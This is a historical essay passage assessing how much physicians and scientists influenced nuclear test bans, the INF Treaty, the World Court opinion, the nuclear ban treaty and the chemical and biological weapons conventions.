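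### Lown, Gorbachev and the test moratorium

Lown had been urging a Soviet halt to nuclear tests since 1983. He argued that one side should take a visible step without waiting for negotiations, and that public opinion would then force the other side to match it. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a senior Soviet diplomat, told him that the newspapers would cover the halt for a day, the Americans would ignore it, and the world would call the Russians liars when Moscow resumed testing some months later.

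Chazov resisted too, because foreigners assumed that anything he said had Politburo approval, and a call for a test halt would not have had it. Lown's assistant prepared three versions of a joint call, and Chazov signed the third minutes before the two men faced the press in Los Angeles in January 1985. This dismayed the Central Committee official travelling with him. Chernenko, the Soviet leader, was dying, and Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded him in March. Lown says that at a banquet in Moscow in May several officials took him aside and told him he had won. At the end of July Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bomb, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined.

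Most of this account rests on Lown's word alone, given nine years later. Others had also lobbied for a halt. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, had made a similar proposal first to the Reagan administration, which turned it down on 31 December 1984, and then to Chernenko in a January letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, Dobrynin brought the text of the Soviet announcement to the group's office in person. Khrushchev had also set a precedent by stopping tests unilaterally in 1958, and Eisenhower had followed. The doctors were probably among the people who suggested the idea to Gorbachev's advisers, and Chazov's signature in Los Angeles may have made it easier to discuss in Moscow, but nobody can show that Gorbachev took the idea from them.

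IPPNW's firmest claim, in its list of milestones, is that Lown and Chazov met Gorbachev and helped persuade him to extend the Soviet test moratorium. Lown (2010) writes in *Unending Frustration* that the conversation took place on 18 December 1985, eight days after the Nobel ceremony, and lasted three hours. The moratorium expired on 31 December. Gorbachev extended it by three months on 15 January 1986, and after further extensions the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

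The timing fits the claim, but Gorbachev had other reasons to extend the halt in testing. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that in October the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania had asked both powers for a twelve-month halt. In mid-December, according to Time, 46 American senators, twelve of them Republicans, wrote to Reagan about a test ban, and a Soviet hint that Moscow might allow foreign inspectors in had persuaded him to offer talks on verification. On New Year's Eve Gorbachev asked his arms negotiators for new ideas. He announced the extension in the same statement as a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, and resuming tests that month would have made the plan look absurd.

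In his 1987 book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev wrote that no serious politician had the right to disregard the doctors' conclusions, but this praise does not explain how he decided about the tests. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits the transnational disarmament movement with the original idea of the moratorium and especially with its continuation when Washington refused to join. That movement included physicists, arms control experts and peace groups as well as doctors. Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, likewise credits disarmament activists in general.

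FBIS (1986), the US service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's further extension of the test halt that August was aimed mainly at Western critics of Reagan's refusal. It also noted that he took unusual trouble to justify the decision to the Soviet public, a sign that he might be under pressure to resume testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reported that he had written to the six leaders that spring that the halt had cost his country something "both militarily and economically". Together, these sources suggest that Gorbachev accepted those losses to influence Western opinion, and that the doctors could help show him it was worth doing. An American Nobel laureate who sat with him for three hours was good evidence of that, so Lown probably strengthened a decision that Gorbachev was already inclined to make.

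The United States never joined the Soviet halt in testing. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had stopped only after testing a new generation of warheads, that the United States still had to test its own for the MX and Trident II missiles, and that nobody could verify a halt. Reagan offered instead to let Soviet observers watch tests in Nevada, according to The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985), but Moscow declined. Lown told Spencer that he panicked when the officials congratulated him in May 1985, because his plan needed a peace movement strong enough to force an American response and he knew that none existed.

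### The physicists' seismometers

A group of physicists set out to overcome the technical objection that nobody could verify a halt. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion scientist who had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and become one of his close advisers, led the Soviet side. His main American partner was Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists. Lown says he introduced them at the Amsterdam congress. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) traces the contact to a letter that Velikhov's committee sent to the federation in 1983, asking whether American scientists still opposed missile defences. Both accounts may be true, in which case the doctors helped to put the physicists in contact.

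In October 1985 Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private Western group might check whether the Soviet Union had stopped testing. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes the project that followed. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run joint seismic stations around the two countries' test sites. Velikhov cleared the proposal over a weekend. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July and began setting up the first of three stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk.

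The stations had to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Explosions produce more of their signal at high frequencies than earthquakes do, so the team chose seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than usual. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev an example in person that July. Instruments in Norway had picked up a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away, during the shaking from a large earthquake in the Pacific, and the explosion was visible only at the higher frequencies.

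Several members of the Politburo disliked letting Americans in without getting anything in return. Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov, as he later told von Hippel, answered, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" In August the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate agreed six years later. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American testing and required negotiations on a complete ban. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

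The physicists have a stronger claim to influence than the doctors. They answered a stated objection about verification by setting up seismic stations, and a vote in Congress followed within weeks. Von Hippel (2024) points out in *Not just Oppenheimer* that the stations also eased the dispute over inspections that had kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Like Lown, he is describing his own work, but others can check the House vote and the stations. The stations could only resolve doubts about verification, however, and the administration also wanted new warheads.

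IPPNW kept campaigning against nuclear tests. It co-sponsored a scientific symposium on a test ban in Las Vegas and started a "Cease-Fire" campaign to protest each time a country tested. In 1990 it held a congress in Kazakhstan with Nevada-Semipalatinsk, a mass movement of people living near the Soviet test site. The last Soviet test took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991. Credit for the closure belongs mostly to the Kazakhs, who had lived with the fallout and could by then pressure a weakening government.

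### The 1987 missile treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The evidence for IPPNW's part in it is a handwritten note that Gorbachev sent with a copy of the treaty when Lown retired from the presidency in 1993. By Lown's account, the note said the treaty would probably not have happened without his help. This looks like excellent evidence on the credit test because Gorbachev signed the treaty, but the note was also part of a retirement gift. In the interview where Lown described it, Spencer asked him how the Soviet leadership had reached its decision on the missiles and whether any foreign influence lay behind it. Lown replied that he did not know if there was any, and suggested that she ask the scientists.

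Zubok and von Hippel give a fuller explanation that does not rely on the doctors' influence. American Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet leaders badly wanted them removed. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending to reform the economy, and the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 made nuclear dangers vivid to his colleagues. At the Reykjavik summit that October, he insisted on a package that tied the missiles in Europe to limits on Reagan's planned missile defence, and the talks collapsed. The treaty became possible when he dropped that link, as his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged in a February 1987 memorandum. Sakharov, newly back from Gorky, urged the same in public, arguing that the American defence scheme would collapse under its own weight.

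So Sakharov, whom Chazov had denounced, has a part in the INF Treaty that is easier to trace than IPPNW's. Lown had asked Gorbachev about Sakharov's exile when they met, and the foreword to Lown's memoir counts the release as a success. But Lown's request was one of many, and Gorbachev did not free Sakharov until a year later. Zubok describes the decision as part of a campaign to win over Western scientists and liberals.

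IPPNW may have had an indirect influence through the mass protests of the early 1980s. The Nation calls the treaty a result of those protests. Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* argues from newly declassified documents that nuclear abolitionists, in governments and on the streets, shifted arms control from limiting weapons to reducing them. Gorbachev accepted terms that grew out of an offer Reagan had made in November 1981, when huge crowds were marching in Western Europe. Some of Reagan's officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* finds that the administration fought the protesters hard but still adapted its policy to the public mood.

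It is hard to say how much of that mood the doctors created. Muller wrote in his diary in April 1982 that the public movement would not have existed without the medical one. Two sociologists argued in 1985 that people had overlooked how much the campaign owed to treating disarmament as a question of health. But the American campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons grew from a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, and the European marches were about missiles due to arrive in particular towns. Doctors made the movement more respectable and gave it some of its best arguments. *Free Speech, the Bomb—and Donald Trump*, in Harvard Magazine, claims that IPPNW helped cut the world's arsenals from more than 50,000 warheads to about 13,000. That is harder to support, because most of those cuts came after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

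## From the World Court to the nuclear ban treaty

Lown and Chazov had aimed their campaign at the two governments with the most warheads. After the Cold War, the doctors increasingly turned to governments without nuclear weapons, which were easier to persuade and held most of the votes in UN bodies. One such body was the World Health Organization (WHO), where doctors could expect a hearing because health ministries send the delegates.

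The WHO had already done some of the groundwork. In 1981, two months after IPPNW's first congress, its annual assembly asked for a committee of medical and public health experts to study nuclear war. The committee published *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* in 1984 and revised it in 1987. It estimated that a one-megaton bomb on a large city would kill more than 1.5 million people and injure as many. A "limited" war, fought with 20 megatons of smaller weapons against military targets in a densely populated region, would kill or seriously injure about nine million people, nearly all civilians. A war using half the world's arsenals would kill more than a billion. The committee concluded that no health service could cope with the injured from a single one-megaton bomb.

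PSR's 1962 argument assumed an attack so large that no outside help would reach Boston. The WHO's argument applied even to one bomb in an otherwise undamaged country, because hundreds of thousands of people with burns and crush injuries would overwhelm the whole country's hospitals. The WHO was also an intergovernmental agency, so diplomats could cite its argument without appearing to side with campaigners.

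### A health question before the judges

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, hears disputes only between states, but UN bodies may ask it for advisory opinions. These are not binding, though governments find them awkward to ignore. Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate, had been urging governments since 1987 to get an opinion on nuclear weapons. In 1992 IPPNW joined an association of lawyers and the International Peace Bureau, an old federation of peace groups, to launch the World Court Project to obtain one.

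IPPNW's members lobbied health ministries, and in May 1993 the WHO's assembly voted by 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions, to ask the Court whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. Opponents said the question was outside the WHO's remit. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court more broadly whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

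The Court answered both requests on 8 July 1996. It refused the WHO's by 11 votes to 3. A specialised agency may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities, and the majority held that this one did not. It reasoned that the WHO has to deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion, but that those effects, and what health services must do about them, are the same whether or not the explosion was lawful. Questions about the use of force and arms control belonged to the UN itself. The World Health Assembly had relied on the argument for prevention that doctors had made since 1962. The majority did not dispute the medical argument, but did not accept that it entitled a health agency to ask whether using nuclear weapons was lawful.

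The General Assembly has no such limits, so the Court answered its question. The judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons and that any use would have to comply with the law of war. They also found, by 11 votes to 3, that no rule comprehensively bans them. They split seven to seven on the main point, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote. The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of war, but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters objected because they thought use would always be illegal, so ten of the fourteen judges accepted at least the general rule.

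The opinion contains some traces of the medical case. The Court wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time" and referred to damage to future generations. It also explained that no customary ban had developed because, although many states had come to regard nuclear weapons as unlawful, others still held firmly to deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate. A campaign could try to change that balance between states.

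The judges added, unanimously, that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. This duty comes from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and other members promised not to acquire the weapons. Little came of this. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear-armed states for failing in this duty. The Court dismissed the cases that went forward, finding that the parties had no legal dispute when the suits began.

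### The doctors start a coalition

The NPT's 2005 review conference ended without agreement on disarmament. Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and IPPNW leader, proposed copying the broad coalition that had campaigned against landmines. IPPNW adopted the idea in 2006 and launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Melbourne in 2007. ICAN soon included hundreds of organisations, most of them not medical, but doctors still helped lead it. Tilman Ruff, an Australian physician, chaired its core group in 2012, according to IPPNW (2012).

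ICAN first wanted a convention that would ban nuclear weapons and set out how states would dismantle them and check on each other. IPPNW had helped draft a model convention in the 1990s. Such a treaty could not work without the nuclear-armed states, which were not interested. Over the next few years ICAN settled on a simpler treaty that would only prohibit the weapons, which other states could negotiate without them. In May 2012 IPPNW and ICAN were among 60 non-governmental groups at an NPT meeting in Vienna, where they pressed delegates for a global ban and described what a nuclear war would do to people.

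### What happens if one goes off

Governments had begun to use similar language. The NPT's 2010 review conference, which did reach agreement, had expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway then invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss only those consequences. Mexico held a second conference at Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria a third in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from about 127 states to 146 and then 158. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT jointly stayed away from Oslo, but the United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference.

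Disarmament meetings are usually about how many warheads a country needs for its security, so states without any can only listen. At these conferences, delegates discussed what would happen if a nuclear weapon exploded and who would help the survivors. Relief agencies and doctors could contribute to that discussion, and so could countries that would receive the fallout or refugees. In Oslo the chair concluded that no state or international body was likely to be able to deal adequately with the immediate emergency. IPPNW also had research showing that distance would not protect anyone. Its 2013 report on famine estimated that a war between India and Pakistan using about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could put two billion people at risk of starvation, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

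The evidence on blast and burns was already known and few governments disputed it, but the conferences gave a large group of states a reason to act on it. At the end of the Vienna meeting, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 states eventually endorsed the pledge. The gap was easy to explain because biological and chemical weapons were already banned globally. IPPNW (2021) credits this humanitarian initiative with producing the ban treaty. The dates support the claim, although many of these states were also angry that the nuclear powers had done so little to keep their 1968 promise. A second NPT review conference failed in 2015, which strengthened the case for working outside the NPT.

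### Negotiating without the nuclear powers

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. The conference opened in New York in March 2017 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, and so did almost all their allies, including Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference. On the first morning the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, explained why outside the hall, joined by diplomats from some twenty countries. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. On 7 July the conference adopted the TPNW by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

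IPPNW had submitted a joint paper to the conference with the World Medical Association, the International Council of Nurses and the World Federation of Public Health Associations. In April, after the first week of talks and before the first draft, it sent a second list of requests, *Additional comments after the first conference session from a planetary health perspective* (2017). Comparing that list with the final text gives a fairly good idea of what the doctors got.

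| IPPNW's request | The treaty adopted in July 2017 |
|---|---|
| State that no adequate health response is possible | The preamble calls the consequences ones that "cannot be adequately addressed" |
| Recognise the greater radiation risk to women and girls | The preamble mentions a "disproportionate impact on women and girls" |
| Recognise harm to indigenous, minority and rural people | The preamble mentions indigenous peoples only |
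| Provide for victims of use and testing | Article 6 requires medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support |
| Ban threats to use nuclear weapons | Article 1 bans them |
| Ban laboratory tests as well as explosions | Article 1 bans testing without defining it |
| Ban the financing of nuclear weapons | No mention, though Article 1 bans assisting any prohibited activity |
| Avoid any encouragement of nuclear power | The preamble affirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy |
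| Allow no withdrawal | States may leave after twelve months' notice |

The doctors got most of what they asked for on medical matters but lost where states had interests of their own, such as civilian reactors or the freedom to leave the treaty. The ICRC, ICAN and several governments wanted many of the same things, and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions already included a duty to help victims, so the doctors' success doesn't prove that they influenced the text. The preamble acknowledges the Red Cross, non-governmental organisations, religious leaders, parliamentarians, academics and the *hibakusha* (survivors of the atomic bombs), but does not mention doctors. ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize that October for drawing attention to the weapons' humanitarian consequences and for its work towards the treaty.

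Doctors had more influence on the nuclear ban treaty than on the 1963 test ban or the 1987 missile treaty, because they founded the main campaign and supplied much of its central argument. But the negotiators already agreed with them, and the governments that disagreed did not take part in the negotiations.

### The first Review Conference

The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification. In September 2025 Kyrgyzstan became the 99th state to sign or join, giving the treaty the support of a majority of the world's countries, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). By 30 November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica. Support is uneven. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026)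 counts 12 parties among the 16 states of Oceania, but lists the Marshall Islands as undecided, despite the nuclear tests there and the lawsuit.

The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off the trust fund that would pay for it. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the Treaty on the Prohibition* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had examined ways to set one up. The fund matters because Article 6 makes the state where victims live responsible for helping them. British and American tests in what is now Kiribati left a small, poor country with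 that duty, and neither Britain nor the United States is a party to the treaty.

Survivors as well as officials spoke at the conference. Setsuko Thurlow, who was a 13-year-old in Hiroshima in 1945, described her sister and her sister's small child begging for water before they died. Karina Lester, from South Australia, whose father went blind after British nuclear tests there in 1953, told Democracy Now! that people still felt the effects (*100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

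Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of IPPNW, delivered its statement on 3 December. She repeated the case for prevention, reminded delegates that the bomb had destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals, and warned that a nuclear winter would leave more than 95 per cent of Finns without adequate food within two years (IPPNW, 2026). "This evidence is the reason this Treaty exists," she said. She also attributed about a million excess cancer deaths to nuclear testing. That figure is much less certain than the hospital count because it depends on multiplying very small radiation doses by the world's population, and nobody can identify the individual deaths. Juva asked the parties to renew the mandate of the treaty's Scientific Advisory Group and to keep health experts on it.

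### New studies of an old subject

Juva welcomed two further inquiries outside the treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the local to the global scale. Its report, due in 2027, will be the UN's first comprehensive study of the subject in nearly four decades. France, Russia and Britain voted against setting up the panel. In May 2025 the WHO's assembly voted to update its own reports on the subject by 2029. AAFP notes that the United States, which had announced its withdrawal from the WHO that January, was absent. The WHO did not take part in any of the ban treaty's meetings until 2025, when it joined a side event that IPPNW organised.

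The panel has a scientific dispute to examine. Forecasts of famine depend on how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the India-Pakistan war and found that far less soot would rise that high than earlier studies had assumed. The scientists behind those studies replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. If the Los Alamos team is right, a regional war would still kill millions in the cities but might not starve people on other continents, and countries far from any target would have less reason to feel threatened. Campaigners took a risk by asking for the study, though a finding in their favour would carry more weight than another report by IPPNW.

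### Stigma, money and the warheads that remain

Critics of the treaty object that no nuclear-armed state has joined and nobody has dismantled a warhead because of it. NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly predicted at the NPT Review Conference that the total would grow. The ban treaty did not cause the recent setbacks in arms control, but it has not prevented them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT's review conference failed that year for the third time running.

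Its supporters reply that they never expected the nuclear powers to sign quickly. They want to stigmatise the weapons so that allies grow uneasy, investors sell and leaders find it harder to make nuclear threats. IPPNW argued in 2017 that duties on states without nuclear weapons could add to the pressure for disarmament. Supporters are also trying to shift the balance the Court described in 1996. If enough states reject deterrence for long enough, it becomes harder to argue that customary law permits nuclear weapons. The Review Conference's declaration fits this aim, since it condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press (2026) reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. But the nuclear powers have objected to the treaty from the start, partly to prevent a customary ban from binding them.

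Some evidence suggests that the ban treaty has stigmatised nuclear weapons. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's parties had condemned all nuclear threats in similar terms five months earlier. But Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine, and China and India had reasons to discourage them whether or not the treaty existed. The French National Assembly's vote to widen support for nuclear test survivors, which ICAN publicised during the Review Conference, is also ambiguous. It shows that a country outside the treaty can move towards one of its aims, but French campaigners had been working for test survivors long before 2017.

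The treaty does not explicitly ban financing nuclear weapons makers, which weakens it. ICAN argues that the ban on assistance covers financing, and some investors have acted without waiting for a legal ruling. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. Such sales barely affect the companies, because governments pay them under long contracts and other investors buy the shares. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have also been urging banks and pension funds to put more money into arms makers.

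Medical evidence cannot settle the argument over deterrence, because its defenders already accept that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and rely on that prospect to prevent it. The Review Conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, disputed that this could work indefinitely, telling delegates that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without their being used, by design or by accident, "defies credibility". That is a judgement about how reliable governments and machines will be over a very long time, which doctors are no better placed to make than generals.

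## Medical evidence in the chemical and biological weapons conventions

Governments had banned chemical and biological weapons in stages, long before Austria spoke of a "legal gap" over nuclear ones. They outlawed the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war in 1925, and the possession of biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Doctors who dealt with gas had treated people injured by it, while those who campaigned against nuclear war after 1945 were mostly describing future casualties.

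### The Red Cross appeal and the Geneva Protocol

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium released about 180 tonnes of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. WHO's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004) repeats a common estimate of 15,000 casualties, a third of them dead, but warns that the records are sparse. Both sides were soon using gas.

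In February 1918 the ICRC's leaders, two of them doctors, appealed to the warring governments to stop using poison gas. Their appeal, published in full as the ICRC's *World War I* (1918), quoted the Hague bans on poison and on weapons causing unnecessary suffering. It also reported that the staff who had collected and nursed gassed soldiers all agreed that the soldiers suffered terribly. The ICRC argued that armies would not stop by themselves, because a commander whose enemy used gas would have to use it too and then find something worse. It therefore wanted an immediate agreement, signed under the Red Cross flag.

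Privately, its leaders were less hopeful. Wilson, the American chargé in Switzerland, cabled Washington that the leaders expected Germany and its allies to refuse, and were urging the Allies to accept at once for the sake of an "immense moral victory" (*File No. 763.72116/532*). The Allies did not take the advice. When a member of parliament asked that Britain keep using gas for as long as its enemies did, the minister, Lord Robert Cecil, answered that this was "entirely a military question" (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1918 vol 103 cc241-2*). Stovall, the American minister in Switzerland, summarised a draft Allied reply that blamed Germany for starting gas warfare (*File No. 763.72116/551*). By then, according to The Trench, a research site on chemical warfare, front-line soldiers regarded gas as one nuisance among many, like rats and shelling. The armies used gas until the armistice.

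In 1925, 44 delegations met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and the conference produced a ban on gas warfare. Forster (2005), then the ICRC's vice-president, says in *Preventing the use of biological and chemical weapons* that the 1918 appeal and a 1921 Red Cross conference added to the momentum for the ban. Other groups also campaigned, including the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, whose papers are collected in Alexander Street's *Why Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign against Chemical Warfare*.

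Doctors play a small part in the diplomatic record of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces its wording to a treaty that five naval powers signed in Washington in 1922. A committee there had concluded that nobody could stop production of poisonous chemicals with ordinary industrial uses, and had proposed legalising gas against military targets. The United States blocked that proposal and substituted a ban. The treaty never took effect because France disliked its rules on submarines and did not ratify it. At Geneva in 1925, the United States tried to restrict trade in chemical weapons. Delegates drew on advice that the League of Nations had commissioned from chemists and bacteriologists, but found no way to separate war gases from industrial chemicals. Smaller states also feared that a trade ban would leave them defenceless against countries with large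 chemical industries. The delegates prohibited use instead.

Poland had proposed that any agreement on gas should also cover bacteria, and nobody objected. The proposal grew out of the experience of Poland's delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who had fought his campaigns amid epidemics of typhus, cholera and influenza.

Some doctors opposed the Geneva Protocol, and the Association of Military Surgeons was among the bodies that argued against ratification when the United States Senate debated it in 1926. Harry Gilchrist, an army doctor who later commanded the Chemical Warfare Service, published figures showing that about 2 per cent of gassed American soldiers had died, against roughly a quarter of those hit by bullets and shells. He took this as evidence that gas was the more humane weapon. His argument was reasonable under the rule against unnecessary suffering, since mortality is one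 measure of suffering. But the low death rate depended on soldiers having gas masks, which civilians lacked, and the comparison counted men who survived with ruined lungs in gas's favour. The Senate did not approve the protocol, and the United States became a party only in 1975.

The one-page protocol bans use but not possession, and it provides for no inspections. Christopher, Cieslak and colleagues note in *Biological Warfare* (1997) that many countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind. They list eight parties that began research on biological weapons after the First World War, including Britain, France, Poland and the Soviet Union.

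### Fifty kilograms of anthrax

In January 1969 the UN Secretary-General asked the WHO to help a group of experts who were writing a report on chemical and biological weapons. This request gave the WHO a stronger basis for its involvement than it would have before the World Court in the 1990s. The UN group used the contribution from the WHO's consultants in its report that July, and the World Health Assembly then asked for the work to continue. This led to *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, published in 1970. The group also had early drafts from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

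Medical Tribune's *UN Report Outlines Dangers In Tear Gas, Defoliant Use* counted 18 scientists, three of them American. The Americans were the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the physician Victor Sidel, a co-author of PSR's 1962 papers.

Like PSR, the consultants worked out the casualties from one plausible attack. A single light bomber flies across the wind, upwind of a city, and drops small bombs along a two-kilometre line, releasing 50 kilograms of dried anthrax spores as a fine cloud. Meselson's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Scientific American, 1970) explains that the consultants allowed for how much of the powder the bombs would disperse, how fast the spores would die, how quickly the cloud would thin out and settle, and how many spores a person must inhale to fall ill. They expected high mortality over at least 20 square kilometres.

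*Anthrax as a Biological Weapon* (Inglesby et al., 1999) reports an estimate that an anthrax attack on a city of five million in a developed country would cause 250,000 casualties, of whom 100,000 would die without treatment. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* instead gives 125,000 infections and 95,000 deaths. Those figures usually accompany the WHO's example of a city of half a million, where the 125,000 are people who fall ill but survive, making 220,000 casualties in total.

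A simple calculation suggests that the quantity is plausible. Meselson wrote that about 50,000 spores, weighing less than a millionth of a gram, would give a person an even chance of infection. Fifty kilograms therefore contains at least 50 billion such doses. If only one part in 100,000 reached anyone's lungs, that would still be 500,000 doses. The death toll looks cautious, if anything, because the WHO's figures imply that 40 per cent of the casualties would die, whereas Meselson described untreated anthrax of the lungs as almost always fatal. He also called the estimate of the area deliberately conservative.

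*Chemical and biological weapons*, Meselson's article for general readers, reported the consultants' conclusion that even limited use of some agents could cause more illness than health services could handle. This was close to the argument about nuclear war, but weaker in one respect. Antibiotics can prevent or cure anthrax if patients get them early, while hospitals have nothing that can undo a burn over most of the body. The consultants' estimate could therefore support either a ban or preparation for an attack. In 1999, Inglesby and his colleagues used it in the AMA's journal to plan treatment for victims of a terrorist attack. The WHO's 2004 edition was largely a guide to preparedness, though its contributors warned that too much faith in preparation could distract governments from prevention.

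### Meselson and the White House

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up all biological weapons and would never be the first to use lethal chemical ones. The WHO's book had not yet appeared, so it cannot have influenced him. The UN's July report, which included material from the WHO, came out during the six-month review that preceded his announcement and may have influenced him. But a more direct explanation for his decision involves one of the WHO's consultants.

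Meselson had come to the subject by chance in 1963 as a summer adviser at the American arms control agency. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, that an officer showed him round Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. When he asked about a seven-storey building with false windows, he was told it made anthrax spores because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He decided this was the strongest argument against them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had every reason not to pioneer a cheap substitute that anyone could copy.

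Meselson spent years putting that argument to officials. He also organised a petition, which more than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). After Nixon made Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, his national security adviser, the two men ran into each other on an airport ramp. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, a thriller about a lethal organism from space by Michael Crichton, who had studied medicine at Harvard but never practised. Kissinger passed the book to the president and told Meselson that it had made a big impression.

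Nixon had left open the status of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, the defence secretary would have allowed only those made by chemists, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. On 20 January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper supporting the State Department's position. *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970) argued that the country would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon chose the State Department's option in February, although Kissinger had recommended the defence secretary's. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on Nixon's credibility had mattered to the president. It repeated a newspaper's question about how he could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism.

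Meselson himself is the main source for his influence, and the decision had other causes. The generals thought little of germ weapons, which were slow and unpredictable. A nerve gas test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep, some of them 40 miles away, and the Senate had voted 91 to 0 for closer control of tests and shipments. Still, the archives hold Meselson's paper with markings by Kissinger's assistant, which is better evidence of influence than most campaigners can offer. The White House was persuaded by an argument about American strategic interest and presidential reputation. The medical evidence mattered chiefly because it established that germ weapons would work well enough to be worth keeping out of other countries' hands.

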